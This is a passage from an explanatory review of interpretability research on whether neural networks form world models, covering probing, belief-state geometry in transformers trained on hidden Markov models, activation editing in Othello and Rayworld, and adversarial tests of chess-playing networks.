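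Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it, and no network processes the name. Predicting coordinates from these vectors gave an R² of 0.47 to 0.57, compared with 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79.

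Most of Llama-2's advantage came from identifying the right country. A predictor given only the country scores 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true values was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though still higher than for the word vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average location. So the 2023 probes were accurate, but their accuracy is poor evidence for anything as detailed as a map.

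Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why text produces such patterns at all. Suppose that the probability of two words i and j appearing near each other is

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼC(d)

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words and C depends only on the distance d between the places or dates they name. Karkada and colleagues proved that word vectors learned from such statistics vary in waves along the underlying scale. The months form a circle, and a linear probe can recover a year by adding up several waves. The circle survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. They found the same shapes inside large language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) likewise found curved representations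 of time and space in Llama-2, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

A model can still use a representation that comes from word statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of a single neuron at different values and found that this changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) adjusted two smaller models' activations for city names to move a probe's estimate closer to the true coordinates or further away. The models became better at naming the city's country when the estimate moved closer and worse when it moved away.

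However, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out, Chen and colleagues tested only how well the activations matched real geography. Pushing activations away from their correct values could harm performance in many ways. A more convincing test would edit the activations to give Tokyo the coordinates of a city in Brazil, then check whether the model outputs that Tokyo is in Brazil.

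Scenes described in a prompt are closer to a game, because the model cannot know the layout in advance. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a direction such as "right" to the activations changed the model's answer about an object's position as intended in 74.3% of cases. But this edit was made at the last token, just before the answer, so it may have made the word "right" more likely without changing any representation of the scene.

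### Where the evidence is decoding alone

The evidence is strongest for facts that determine which continuations are possible, such as which piece is on a square, where a maze has an opening, or which intersection the taxi is at. Researchers have made specific edits to models' representations of these facts and observed the changes in behaviour they predicted. Facts about the player can also be decoded, but they are harder to separate from the position. For the locations of cities and the dates of events, nearly all the evidence still comes from decoding.

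*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) trained transformers on records of checkers games. Linear probes read the board more accurately from these networks than from networks with random weights, but the study did not edit the activations. An eight-layer network trained on human games generated 99% legal moves. A version trained on random games rarely produced a fully legal sequence, yet probes read the board from its activations about as well. The scoring was strict, since one wrong character made a whole sequence invalid, but a readable board still did not guarantee legal play.

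## How does a network represent uncertainty about the world?

In Othello, the moves determine the board, so an ideal predictor never has to guess what is on a square. Other records leave the state uncertain, as when a poker player cannot see the other players' cards. An ideal predictor then gives every possible state a probability and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. This probability distribution is called a belief state.

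### Tracking a hidden state

The simplest process that requires a belief state is a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each step, the process is in one of several hidden states. It randomly produces a visible signal, then randomly stays in that state or moves to another. The probabilities for both depend only on the current state.

Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and each persists to the next step with probability 0.9. Signal 1 has a probability of 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, and the only other signal is 0. An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the signals starts with a probability of 0.5 for A. If the first signal is 1, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the signal in that state, and divides by the total:

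P(A | 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727

Before the next signal, the process may switch states, so the belief for the next step is

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682

The belief of 0.727 is about the state that produced the signal, and the belief of 0.682 is about the state that will produce the next one. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses the belief about the next step as the target for its probes, because a network has to predict a signal before seeing it. A linear probe that can read one belief can also read the other, since 0.682 is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.727. But an edit aimed at the wrong one would lead to the wrong prediction.

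The order of the signals matters too. After 1 and then 0, the probability that the process is in A is 0.38, while after 0 and then 1 it is 0.51. A predictor that only counted signals would give the same probability for both orders.

### When the observer acts

Now suppose that the observer can do something that swaps the two states with probability 0.9. The first signal is again 1, which raises A to 0.727, and the observer then takes this action. The belief for the next step becomes

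0.727 × 0.1 + 0.273 × 0.9 ≈ 0.318

The same signal now makes B the more likely state. If the next signal is also 1, the probability of A rises to 0.554. An observer who ignored the swap would calculate 0.851. The observer therefore has to include its own action to track the state correctly, which is one reason to look for a self-model in systems that act.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods for this kind of problem from operations research into AI. In the general update, which *VOiLA* (2026), a more recent planning method, also uses, the observer holds a belief b, takes an action a and then observes o:

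b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum runs over all old states s and gives the probability that the action has led to the new state s′. The first factor weights this by the probability of the observation in s′. Dividing by N, the total over all new states, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new belief contains everything in the history of actions and observations that helps predict what comes next.

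*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) similarly describes environments by how they turn sequences of actions into outcomes. If an agent senses but never acts, this description reduces to an HMM. Most experiments on belief states in transformers use this passive case.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and looked for the correct belief states in the transformers' activations. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. It stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state has its own letter, which it produces 85% of the time.

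A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and at the centre all three are equally likely. After a first letter A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), close to the first corner. After A and then B, it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), which lies between the first and second corners, closer to the second.

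Each letter in effect maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy near that letter's corner. The copy for B contains smaller copies for AB, BB and CB, each of which contains three more, and so on. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The network's training data contain only strings of letters, not this pattern.

For every input sequence, Shai and colleagues computed the correct belief b. They then used linear regression to predict it from h, the 64 numbers in the residual stream at the last layer:

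b ≈ Wh + c

The predicted points closely reproduced the fractal. A regression with this many inputs might produce a chosen shape by accident, so the researchers tested this by fitting one to the same shape with its points assigned to the wrong sequences. That regression put every point near the centre. The original regression worked about as well when they fitted it on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

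In Mess3, one can compute the belief from the correct probabilities for the next letter, so a network that predicts well must contain the belief in some form. The experiment also shows that a linear map can recover it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes the belief by Bayesian updating. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which reuses their trained network, points out that they also did not edit the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed.

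### Beyond the next token

A harder test uses different beliefs that imply the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random binary digit. If an observer has seen only "01", the next digit is random and the one after it is certain to be 0. After only "10", the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A network that treated the two cases alike would predict the next digit just as well but the one after it less well.

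The theory of computational mechanics turns this into a definition. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability:

P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂) for every future

Causal states are the smallest summary of the past that allows optimal prediction. *Computational Mechanics* sets out the theory and a procedure for finding them. The procedure first groups pasts that lead to the same prediction for the next observation, then splits any group whose members lead to different predictions for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on.

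For the repeating process, an observer who has worked out the rhythm needs only three causal states: the next digit is 0, 1 or random. The example with A and B has infinitely many, because each belief gives the next signal a different probability. Predicting a process can therefore require many more distinctions than generating it. But if signal 1 were equally likely in A and B, there would be only one causal state, because the hidden state would not affect what the observer sees, and a network would not need to track it. Researchers have also used this idea to explain why some edits fail.

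The second main process that Shai and colleagues used produces two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer moves among 36 beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next digit. The regression could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the last, but it succeeded when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one vector. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31).

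The network's architecture explains why beliefs can be spread over layers. The last layer feeds only into the next prediction, so it can drop a distinction that matters only for later predictions. Attention at later positions can still retrieve that distinction from earlier layers. A probe that reads one layer at a time can therefore miss a belief the network holds. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So training seems to produce linear representations even where the task doesn't require them.

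An observer can also be uncertain about which process is running. Simplex, a research organisation that grew out of this work, describes an experiment in which each sequence comes from tossing one of 29 coins, whose chances of heads are evenly spaced between almost 0 and almost 1. Before the first toss, the best estimate of the chance of heads is 50%. After one head, coins that favour heads become more likely, and the predicted chance of another head rises to about 66%. If the coin is fair, this prediction is worse than the first, and it recovers only after more tosses. Networks trained on such sequences showed the same temporary decline. Simplex compares this to a language model inferring from a prompt whether the text comes from Reddit, Wikipedia or a Python program.

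### How attention approximates the update

Each Bayesian update starts from the previous belief, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Othello-GPT faces the same difficulty with flipped discs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, worked out what a single attention layer can do instead. It adds up contributions from the current token and earlier ones, and what a token contributes cannot depend on the tokens around it. The best estimate of this form is

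belief now ≈ π + Σₖ [P(state now | token k steps ago) − π]

Here π is the belief without any evidence. Each token contributes the change it would cause if the observer had seen no other token. Piotrowski and colleagues call this constrained belief updating.

In the example with A and B, a signal of 1 raises the probability of A by 0.227. This effect is multiplied by 0.8 at every step because the state may have switched. After two signals of 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.227 + 0.182 = 0.909, while the correct belief is 0.851. After three, the sum is 1.055, which is too large to be a probability, while the correct belief is 0.905. The approximation overshoots because it counts each signal as if it were the first evidence for A.

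Piotrowski and colleagues derived predictions from the formula and tested them on one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, attention to a token k steps back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)ᵏ, regardless of the letter there. At x = 0.15, it should fall by 45% with each step back. The measured attention followed this pattern. The vectors that attention adds for the three letters pointed towards the corners of a triangle, also as predicted.

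Between the attention layer and the MLP, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the one the approximation predicts and differed from the one the correct beliefs form. After the MLP, they closely matched the correct beliefs. The MLP evidently corrects the sum at each position separately.

If x is greater than 1/3, the process tends to leave its current state, and 1 − 3x is negative. A letter then counts as evidence for a state at one step and against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single attention head should not be able to produce this alternation. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. In networks with two heads, the heads solved the problem by adding vectors that point in opposite directions.

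This is better evidence for a form of belief updating than the regression alone, because the theory correctly predicted several features of how the network works internally. However, the match gradually worsened as the chance of each state producing its own letter fell below about 20% or rose above about 60%. Piotrowski and colleagues also did not fully explain how the MLP makes its correction, and networks with many layers may do something more complicated.

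### Hidden cards

Poker is closer to the games in the earlier experiments, except that part of the state is hidden. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with shared cards. The six simulated players had randomly chosen styles and bet partly on the basis of their estimated chances of winning.

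A linear probe identified the type of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe did so about 98% of the time. The visible cards determine the hand type, so identifying it involves no uncertainty. To look for a belief about hidden cards, the researchers concealed all private cards except the first player's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's chance of winning. Its predictions correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated games.

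This is weak evidence for a belief state. The chance of winning is a single number, whereas a belief state would give probabilities for the cards the other players might hold. The chance of winning also depends heavily on the first player's own cards and the shared ones, so the probe may have been detecting the strength of the visible hand. That would fit with the first few layers giving the best predictions, although Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard whatever they don't need for predicting the next token. A better test would compare games with the same visible cards but different bets, because bets carry information about hidden cards. Kamel and colleagues do not report editing the network's estimate.

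A probe's uncertainty is also easy to confuse with the network's. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, trained probes to give a probability for each position a language model might occupy in a small grid. The prompt always showed the whole grid, including the model's position, so the model had no reason to be uncertain about where it was. Yet the probes' probabilities were more spread out after the model reasoned about its next move than before, while its moves fitted the decoded positions better. The most likely explanation is that the position had become harder to read from the activations at that point in the text.

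### Belief states in ordinary text

Language has far more hidden states than Mess3. Shai and colleagues note that a complete belief about these states would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it. It could do this by keeping separate beliefs about things that vary independently. A joint belief about five independent processes with three states each needs 242 numbers, but separate beliefs need 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers trained on several HMMs at once keep separate beliefs, in nearly perpendicular directions.

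Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden state to otherwise ordinary text to get closer to real language. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. An observer with full knowledge of this procedure could name the active direction 76.2% of the time.

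Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone. A linear regression on its activations predicted the ideal observer's belief with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7% of the time. Another network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents. So most of the first network's R² comes from recognising the style of recent tokens, and only the 0.08 difference comes from having learned how the hidden state moves. Consistent with this, the two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where knowing the possible moves does not help. Jerpelea did not edit the beliefs to test whether the network's output would change.

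*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) provides evidence from editing a model's activations, though for a much simpler kind of prompt. A pretrained language model read long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Its predictions came to match each list's average and spread, and its activations for different averages lay along a curve. Moving the activations along this curve changed the average of its predictions but left their spread about the same. Moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve changed the average and also widened the spread.

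Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model trained on ordinary text, without deciding in advance what they should be about. Levinson took the 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found at one layer, grouped those with related directions, and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. The method recovered all five hidden processes from an artificial network trained on them at once, and it found 13 candidate groups in Gemma.

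Such a shape can arise without a belief state if each feature covers its own part of the shape. In that case, the best single feature should predict the next token as well as the position within the shape does. In 5 of the 13 groups, position predicted better, either near the corners, in the interior or in both. It did not do so in any of the three control groups, which were made from randomly chosen features. Levinson treats this contrast as the main result, but three controls are very few. If the 5 successes had fallen at random among all 16 groups, there would still be a 29% chance that none of them was a control.

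The most promising group seems to concern grammatical person, with a triangle whose corners correspond to the third, first and second person. Pushing the activations towards a corner produced the matching kind of text with a score of 0.419, the highest of any group, but one of the controls reached 0.358. The second-person corner was hardly recognisable even in unedited text. In the interior of the triangle, the best single feature predicted the next token better than position in the triangle did. This is a serious problem because a belief state would represent uncertainty in the interior and certainty at the corners.

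Levinson could not establish that any of these positions represent probabilities. Features of the text that tend to occur together could produce the same shapes, and a position between two corners might mean that a passage mixes two styles. For Mess3, researchers can compute the correct belief after every letter and compare it with the activations. Nobody has a comparable set of correct beliefs for ordinary text, and Levinson argues that the next step is to build datasets with reliable labels.

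## When is a readable state not the one the model uses?

Even with reliable labels, an accurate probe can mislead us about a network. The probe may have learned to compute the answers itself instead of reading them from the network, the fact may already be easy to read from the input, or the network may hold the information without using it. Each possibility requires a different check.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

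Suppose someone assigns every English word a random number from 1 to 45, then trains a probe to recover these numbers from a language model's activations. The model cannot represent the numbers, since it finished training before anyone made them up. The probe can still predict them accurately if the activations identify each word and the probe memorises its number.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, call this a control task. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech, again with 45 possible answers, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer.

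A linear probe identified the part of speech 97.2% of the time and the random number 71.2% of the time, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units identified the part of speech 97.3% of the time and the random number 92.8% of the time. Its success with parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have learned almost any assignment of labels to words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on random numbers to 80.6% but left its accuracy on parts of speech at 97.2%.

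The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the score fell substantially when the language model had random weights, presumably because the words were harder to recognise from the activations. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing networks or layers.

For networks that track a changing state, researchers can instead shuffle the labels between sequences. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), each control probe had to predict the series of states from a different sequence. When the state was parity (whether a count is odd or even), the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate and the control probes stayed at 50%, a gap too large for memorisation to explain.

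### Facts that the input already gives away

A selective probe may still read a state that the network did not have to compute. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* therefore counts a world model as learned only if no probe of the same kind can read that state directly from the input.

Barenholtz applied this standard to claims that language models represent pain and emotions, using static word vectors as the input. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words was enough to separate descriptions of pain from closely matched sentences about fear, sadness or harmless sensations. In a random pair with one sentence of each kind, the one about pain scored higher 85% to 88% of the time.

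The same method recognised twelve emotions about equally well in stories written by a language model that was told never to name the emotion. Stories about grief share vocabulary whether or not the word "grief" appears, so leaving it out doesn't rule out an explanation by word associations. Language models still did better than the word vectors on several tests, and Barenholtz's comparison does not address experiments in which editing such activations changed a model's behaviour.

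### Information that the network ignores

To test whether a network uses a fact, researchers can remove the fact from its activations. This takes half of the mirror-image edit. In the example of the key in the chest, the activations h = (1.5, 0.5) had a score of 2.5 along the probe's direction w = (2, −1). Removing that direction means subtracting the whole of h's component along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w = (1.5, 0.5) − 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.5, 1)

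The new score is 0 whatever the starting point, so the probe no longer indicates where the key is.

After one direction is removed, another probe might still find the fact along a different one. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a new probe after each removal, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction cannot show whether a network needs the information.

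Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. With every word visible, its accuracy was normally about 94%. Removing part-of-speech information lowered this to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Accuracy recovered fully when they supplied the part of speech as an explicit label and retrained the output step. BERT evidently uses part-of-speech information at that layer.

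Phrase boundaries gave a different result. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy when the words were visible. When BERT had to guess hidden words, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did. So the information was readable but had little or no effect on the output from that layer on, though BERT may have used it earlier.

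Removing information from a model's states is uninformative when it takes out too much. To erase grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but it also fell to 12% when they removed 738 random directions. Even a successful removal shows only that something in those directions mattered, whereas editing the state tests a specific prediction about how the model's behavior will change.

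### Othello with simpler rules

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, used edits to find out how the environment affects what a network represents. They trained the same eight-layer transformer separately on ordinary Othello and three simpler games. In the first, a player can place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. The second keeps the ordinary placement rule, but enclosed discs don't flip. The third combines both changes.

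After 20 moves of a game, the researchers changed the colour of one disc, worked out which moves would then be legal, and checked whether the edited network predicted them. They compared three kinds of edit:

- **Linear steering** makes the smallest change to the activations that moves a linear probe's reading to the new board. The researchers also tried smaller and larger versions of this change.
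- **Gradient steering** uses a nonlinear probe, as in Li and colleagues' original edits.
- **An inverse map** works in the opposite direction from a probe. It is a small network trained to predict the activations from the board. The researchers give it the new board and write its output over the activations at one layer.

The inverse map is trained only on ordinary pairs of boards and activations, not on the outputs that the edits should produce. It doesn't rely on any direction found by a probe, so it can succeed where steering fails.

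To score an edit, let d_old be the distance from the network's prediction to the correct prediction for the original board, and let d_new be the prediction's distance to the correct one for the edited board. Both distances include only the squares where a move is legal on just one of the two boards.

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

The index is +1 if the prediction fits the new board perfectly and −1 if it still fits the old one. Brodjian and colleagues call an edit successful if the index is at least +0.4 and the error over the whole output falls by at least a quarter.

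The probe scores below are the share of errors that a linear probe avoids compared with always guessing each square's most common value. The last three columns show the Edit Index.

| Game | Probe on raw moves | Probe on untrained network | Probe on trained network | Linear steering | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
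| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

In the last game, a linear probe reads the board perfectly even from an untrained network, and every edit fails. This is because, under the rules, each square can only ever hold one colour. The four starting discs form a checkerboard, and the first new disc has to enclose one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed disc doesn't flip, so the colours along that line alternate. Every later move extends the same pattern.

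A network can therefore play this game using only which squares are occupied and whose turn it is. The probe can compute the colours from that information, but the network doesn't need to represent them separately. Its training data also contains no information about which moves would be legal if a square held the other colour.

In ordinary Othello, the edits worked about equally well on boards that a legal game can reach and boards that it can't, so an edited board being unreachable is not enough to explain the failures.

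The results for the game with adjacent placement and no flips are harder to interpret. A disc's colour still affects which moves are legal, but no edit worked across the whole game. An inverse map fitted only to activations after 20 moves did work, with an index of +0.86. It also worked after 18 or 22 moves, but failed after 19 or 21, when the other player is to move. The network evidently uses the colours in some form that the more general probes and maps did not capture.

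Brodjian and colleagues also found that ordinary Othello edits by linear steering and the inverse map worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 on, although probes read the board most accurately near the end of the network. Preventing the last two layers from reading earlier moves hardly worsened the predictions, but doing the same from layer 5 on worsened them much more. The network seems to assemble the board by about layer 5 and then compute the legal moves from it, which fits Hazineh and colleagues' earlier finding that late edits have no effect.

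### A world seen through rays

Brodjian and colleagues' second environment, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat area. An observer at a fixed point casts 128 rays into the area, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing. The network receives one row of these 128 values per time step and predicts the next row. It is never given a disc's distance directly, but a closer disc covers more rays.

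The environment state is the discs' positions and velocities. Linear probes recovered it with an R² of 0.87 from the trained network, 0.74 from an untrained one and 0.31 from the raw frames. In Othello, the raw moves were the stricter baseline, so a careful study needs to probe both an untrained network and the raw input. A nonlinear probe reached 0.97 on the trained network and 0.95 on the untrained one, so its accuracy is almost no evidence of learning.

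The researchers edited the state by moving one disc to a random new position. Linear steering had an index of −0.10 and gradient steering −0.16. After a full-sized linear edit, the probe's output was exactly the new position, but the predicted frame did not change to match. The inverse map reached +0.59 and succeeded in every version of Rayworld they tried.

The inverse map's success does not mean that the network represents positions. When Brodjian and colleagues fed each layer's activations straight into the final output step, a rough version of the next frame appeared after layer 3, the same depth at which the inverse map began to work. They conclude that the network stores a partly finished picture of the next frame in its activations.

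The inverse map may do much of the drawing itself, just as a nonlinear probe can compute a fact the network doesn't represent. A separate network of the same size, trained to draw frames directly from positions, scored +0.61. Results from a flexible editor therefore need as much caution as results from a flexible probe.

Steering worked better when the probes described how the discs look from the observer's position. In a version with only five rays, where the researchers grouped positions by which rays a disc covers, linear steering reached +0.51 and gradient steering +0.60. These groups are also coarser than exact positions, which may explain some of the improvement, since evenly spaced groups helped too, though less. The results fit a network that predicts the next picture from recent pictures without first working out where the discs are.

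The edits also didn't last. In one set of tests, the inverse map scored +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 on the one after. A transformer rereads the whole history at each step, and the earlier frames still showed the disc on its old path. To make the change last, Brodjian and colleagues had to rewrite those frames too.

### What prediction requires

Brodjian and colleagues explain these results in terms of causal states, the smallest summaries of the past that allow optimal prediction. They suggest that in ordinary Othello, few summaries simpler than the board would predict equally well, so training favours representing the board. In the game where every square has a fixed colour, the occupied squares and the player to move are enough for optimal prediction. They hypothesise that good prediction in Rayworld requires less than the full set of positions and velocities.

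If this is right, making prediction more demanding should make the state more editable. Their definition of causal states also allows for outside inputs, such as a camera's viewpoint, that the network does not have to predict. Two pasts then count as the same only if they lead to the same predictions for every possible series of inputs. With more possible inputs, more predictions have to match, so the summary of the past has to preserve more distinctions.

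A test of this showed the network each frame of Rayworld from a different viewpoint. The network was given the next viewpoint only after it had processed the current frame, and the step that predicted the next frame could read only the activations computed before then. Those activations therefore had to contain the information needed to predict the next frame from any viewpoint. With eight rays, linear steering towards exact positions improved from +0.21 to +0.55, and gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.42.

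As the theory predicts, the gain disappeared when the predicting step could read the whole history. The network could then gather what it needed after it had the viewpoint.

This is good evidence for their account, but it comes mainly from one version of the environment. With 128 rays, the indices rose only to +0.20 and +0.14, which still counts as failure by their standard. They also don't report results for a network with the same restricted access to the history but a fixed viewpoint, so forcing everything through one set of activations might account for part of the gain. They suggest that an agent's possible future actions would work the same way as unknown viewpoints.

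### Same state, same continuations

Researchers can also test for a world model without looking at activations. The simplest test is whether the network's next move is legal, but this can be a very weak test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

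Two positions may allow the same next move and differ only much later. A theorem from the study of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, guarantees that some sequence of moves will separate any two distinct states in the simplest description of such a system. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this:

- If two histories lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
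- If they lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are legal after one and reject them after the other.

Probes of the Manhattan taxi networks identified the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. The network trained on random walks passed the first test for 50% of states, while those trained on the shortest or nearly shortest routes passed for only 5% to 10%. On the second test, the random-walk network identified all the continuations that separate two states, while the others identified fewer than a quarter.

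The differences affected how well the networks handled detours. When the researchers replaced 10% of each network's turns with random legal ones, the network trained on random walks always still completed a valid route, but the one trained on shortest routes did so only 8% of the time.

Li and colleagues' two Othello networks differed even more. The network trained on random games passed the same-state test 98% of the time, and the one trained on championship games passed 0% of the time. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship games contain much less information about the rules.

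The same-state test is strict. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after one history, and a pair of histories failed if the model gave any step in them a probability below 1% after the other history. The random-walk taxi network scored 50% on this test, but 100% when only the next turn counted. The lower score is therefore compatible with Beckmann and colleagues' finding that the network's activations identify nearly every intersection. The network usually represents the taxi's location correctly, but the chance of at least one mistake grows with the length of the route.

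### Adapting to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether trained networks use a model of the world to draw conclusions from little data, as scientists do. In their Othello experiment, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a small number of games with these labels. They then checked whether the network predicted the same label for two new games that led to the same board.

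A network that generalised from the board would always give the same answer for the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 on this, about the same as an untrained network (0.71). It scored 0.62 on giving different answers for different boards, worse than the untrained network's 0.84. It was especially likely to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. Models trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

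This is compatible with probes reading the Othello board almost perfectly, because the two methods measure different things. A probe can read the board from a middle layer, while further training starts from a network whose later layers have already turned the board into move predictions. These Othello models also chose legal moves only about 90% of the time, much less often than Li and colleagues' network, so they may have represented the board less well to begin with.

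The 2025 study also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted their next positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used an automatic search to find a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three left out distance altogether. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law.

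The comparison is not entirely fair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly have learned that mass from the positions alone. But distance was available from the positions, and the network still failed to apply the inverse-square rule.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the network failed, and contrasts a model that fits the geometry of orbits with one that represents the forces behind them. Kepler's ellipses also predict orbits very well without any concept of force. So the experiment is strong evidence that this network did not generalise from Newton's laws, but the network may have had a simpler model of how planets move.

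### Searching for failures

Average accuracy can hide a network's rare failures. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such failures in chess. They trained 24 transformers on random games or games between skilled players, and had each one play black against a program designed to provoke an illegal move. At every turn, the program chose the legal move that maximized the probability the network gave to any single illegal reply.

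The networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. But one of them, trained on 10 million random games, eventually made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random and 17% when white played the moves the network gave the highest probability.

A single mistake anywhere in the game counted as a failure, so the network could have a high failure rate even if most of its moves were legal. Even an error rate of 0.25% per move would produce at least one illegal move in about 16% of games with 70 moves by the network. But the gap between 17% and 97% shows that the errors cluster in positions an opponent can find.

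Networks trained on human games looked more reliable at first. The strongest attack succeeded against one of them in just under 40% of games, but in 86% when the game began with 60 random moves. The network had seemed reliable partly because its games stayed close to positions that people normally reach.

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that the board their probes read mostly has no causal role in choosing moves. An opponent that tried to make the probe misread the board was much less effective. For the networks with the most training data, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the board that the probe reported. The probe was usually right about the board when the network made an illegal move. Training networks to report the board as well as the next move hardly improved their play.

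However, they placed their probes at the last layer, and in Othello the network has finished using the board by then. Karvonen's edits also changed the moves of similar chess networks as a change of board should. More plausibly, the copy of the board at the last layer isn't the one that guides the moves, and the network sometimes fails to turn a correct board into a legal move.

### Partial world models

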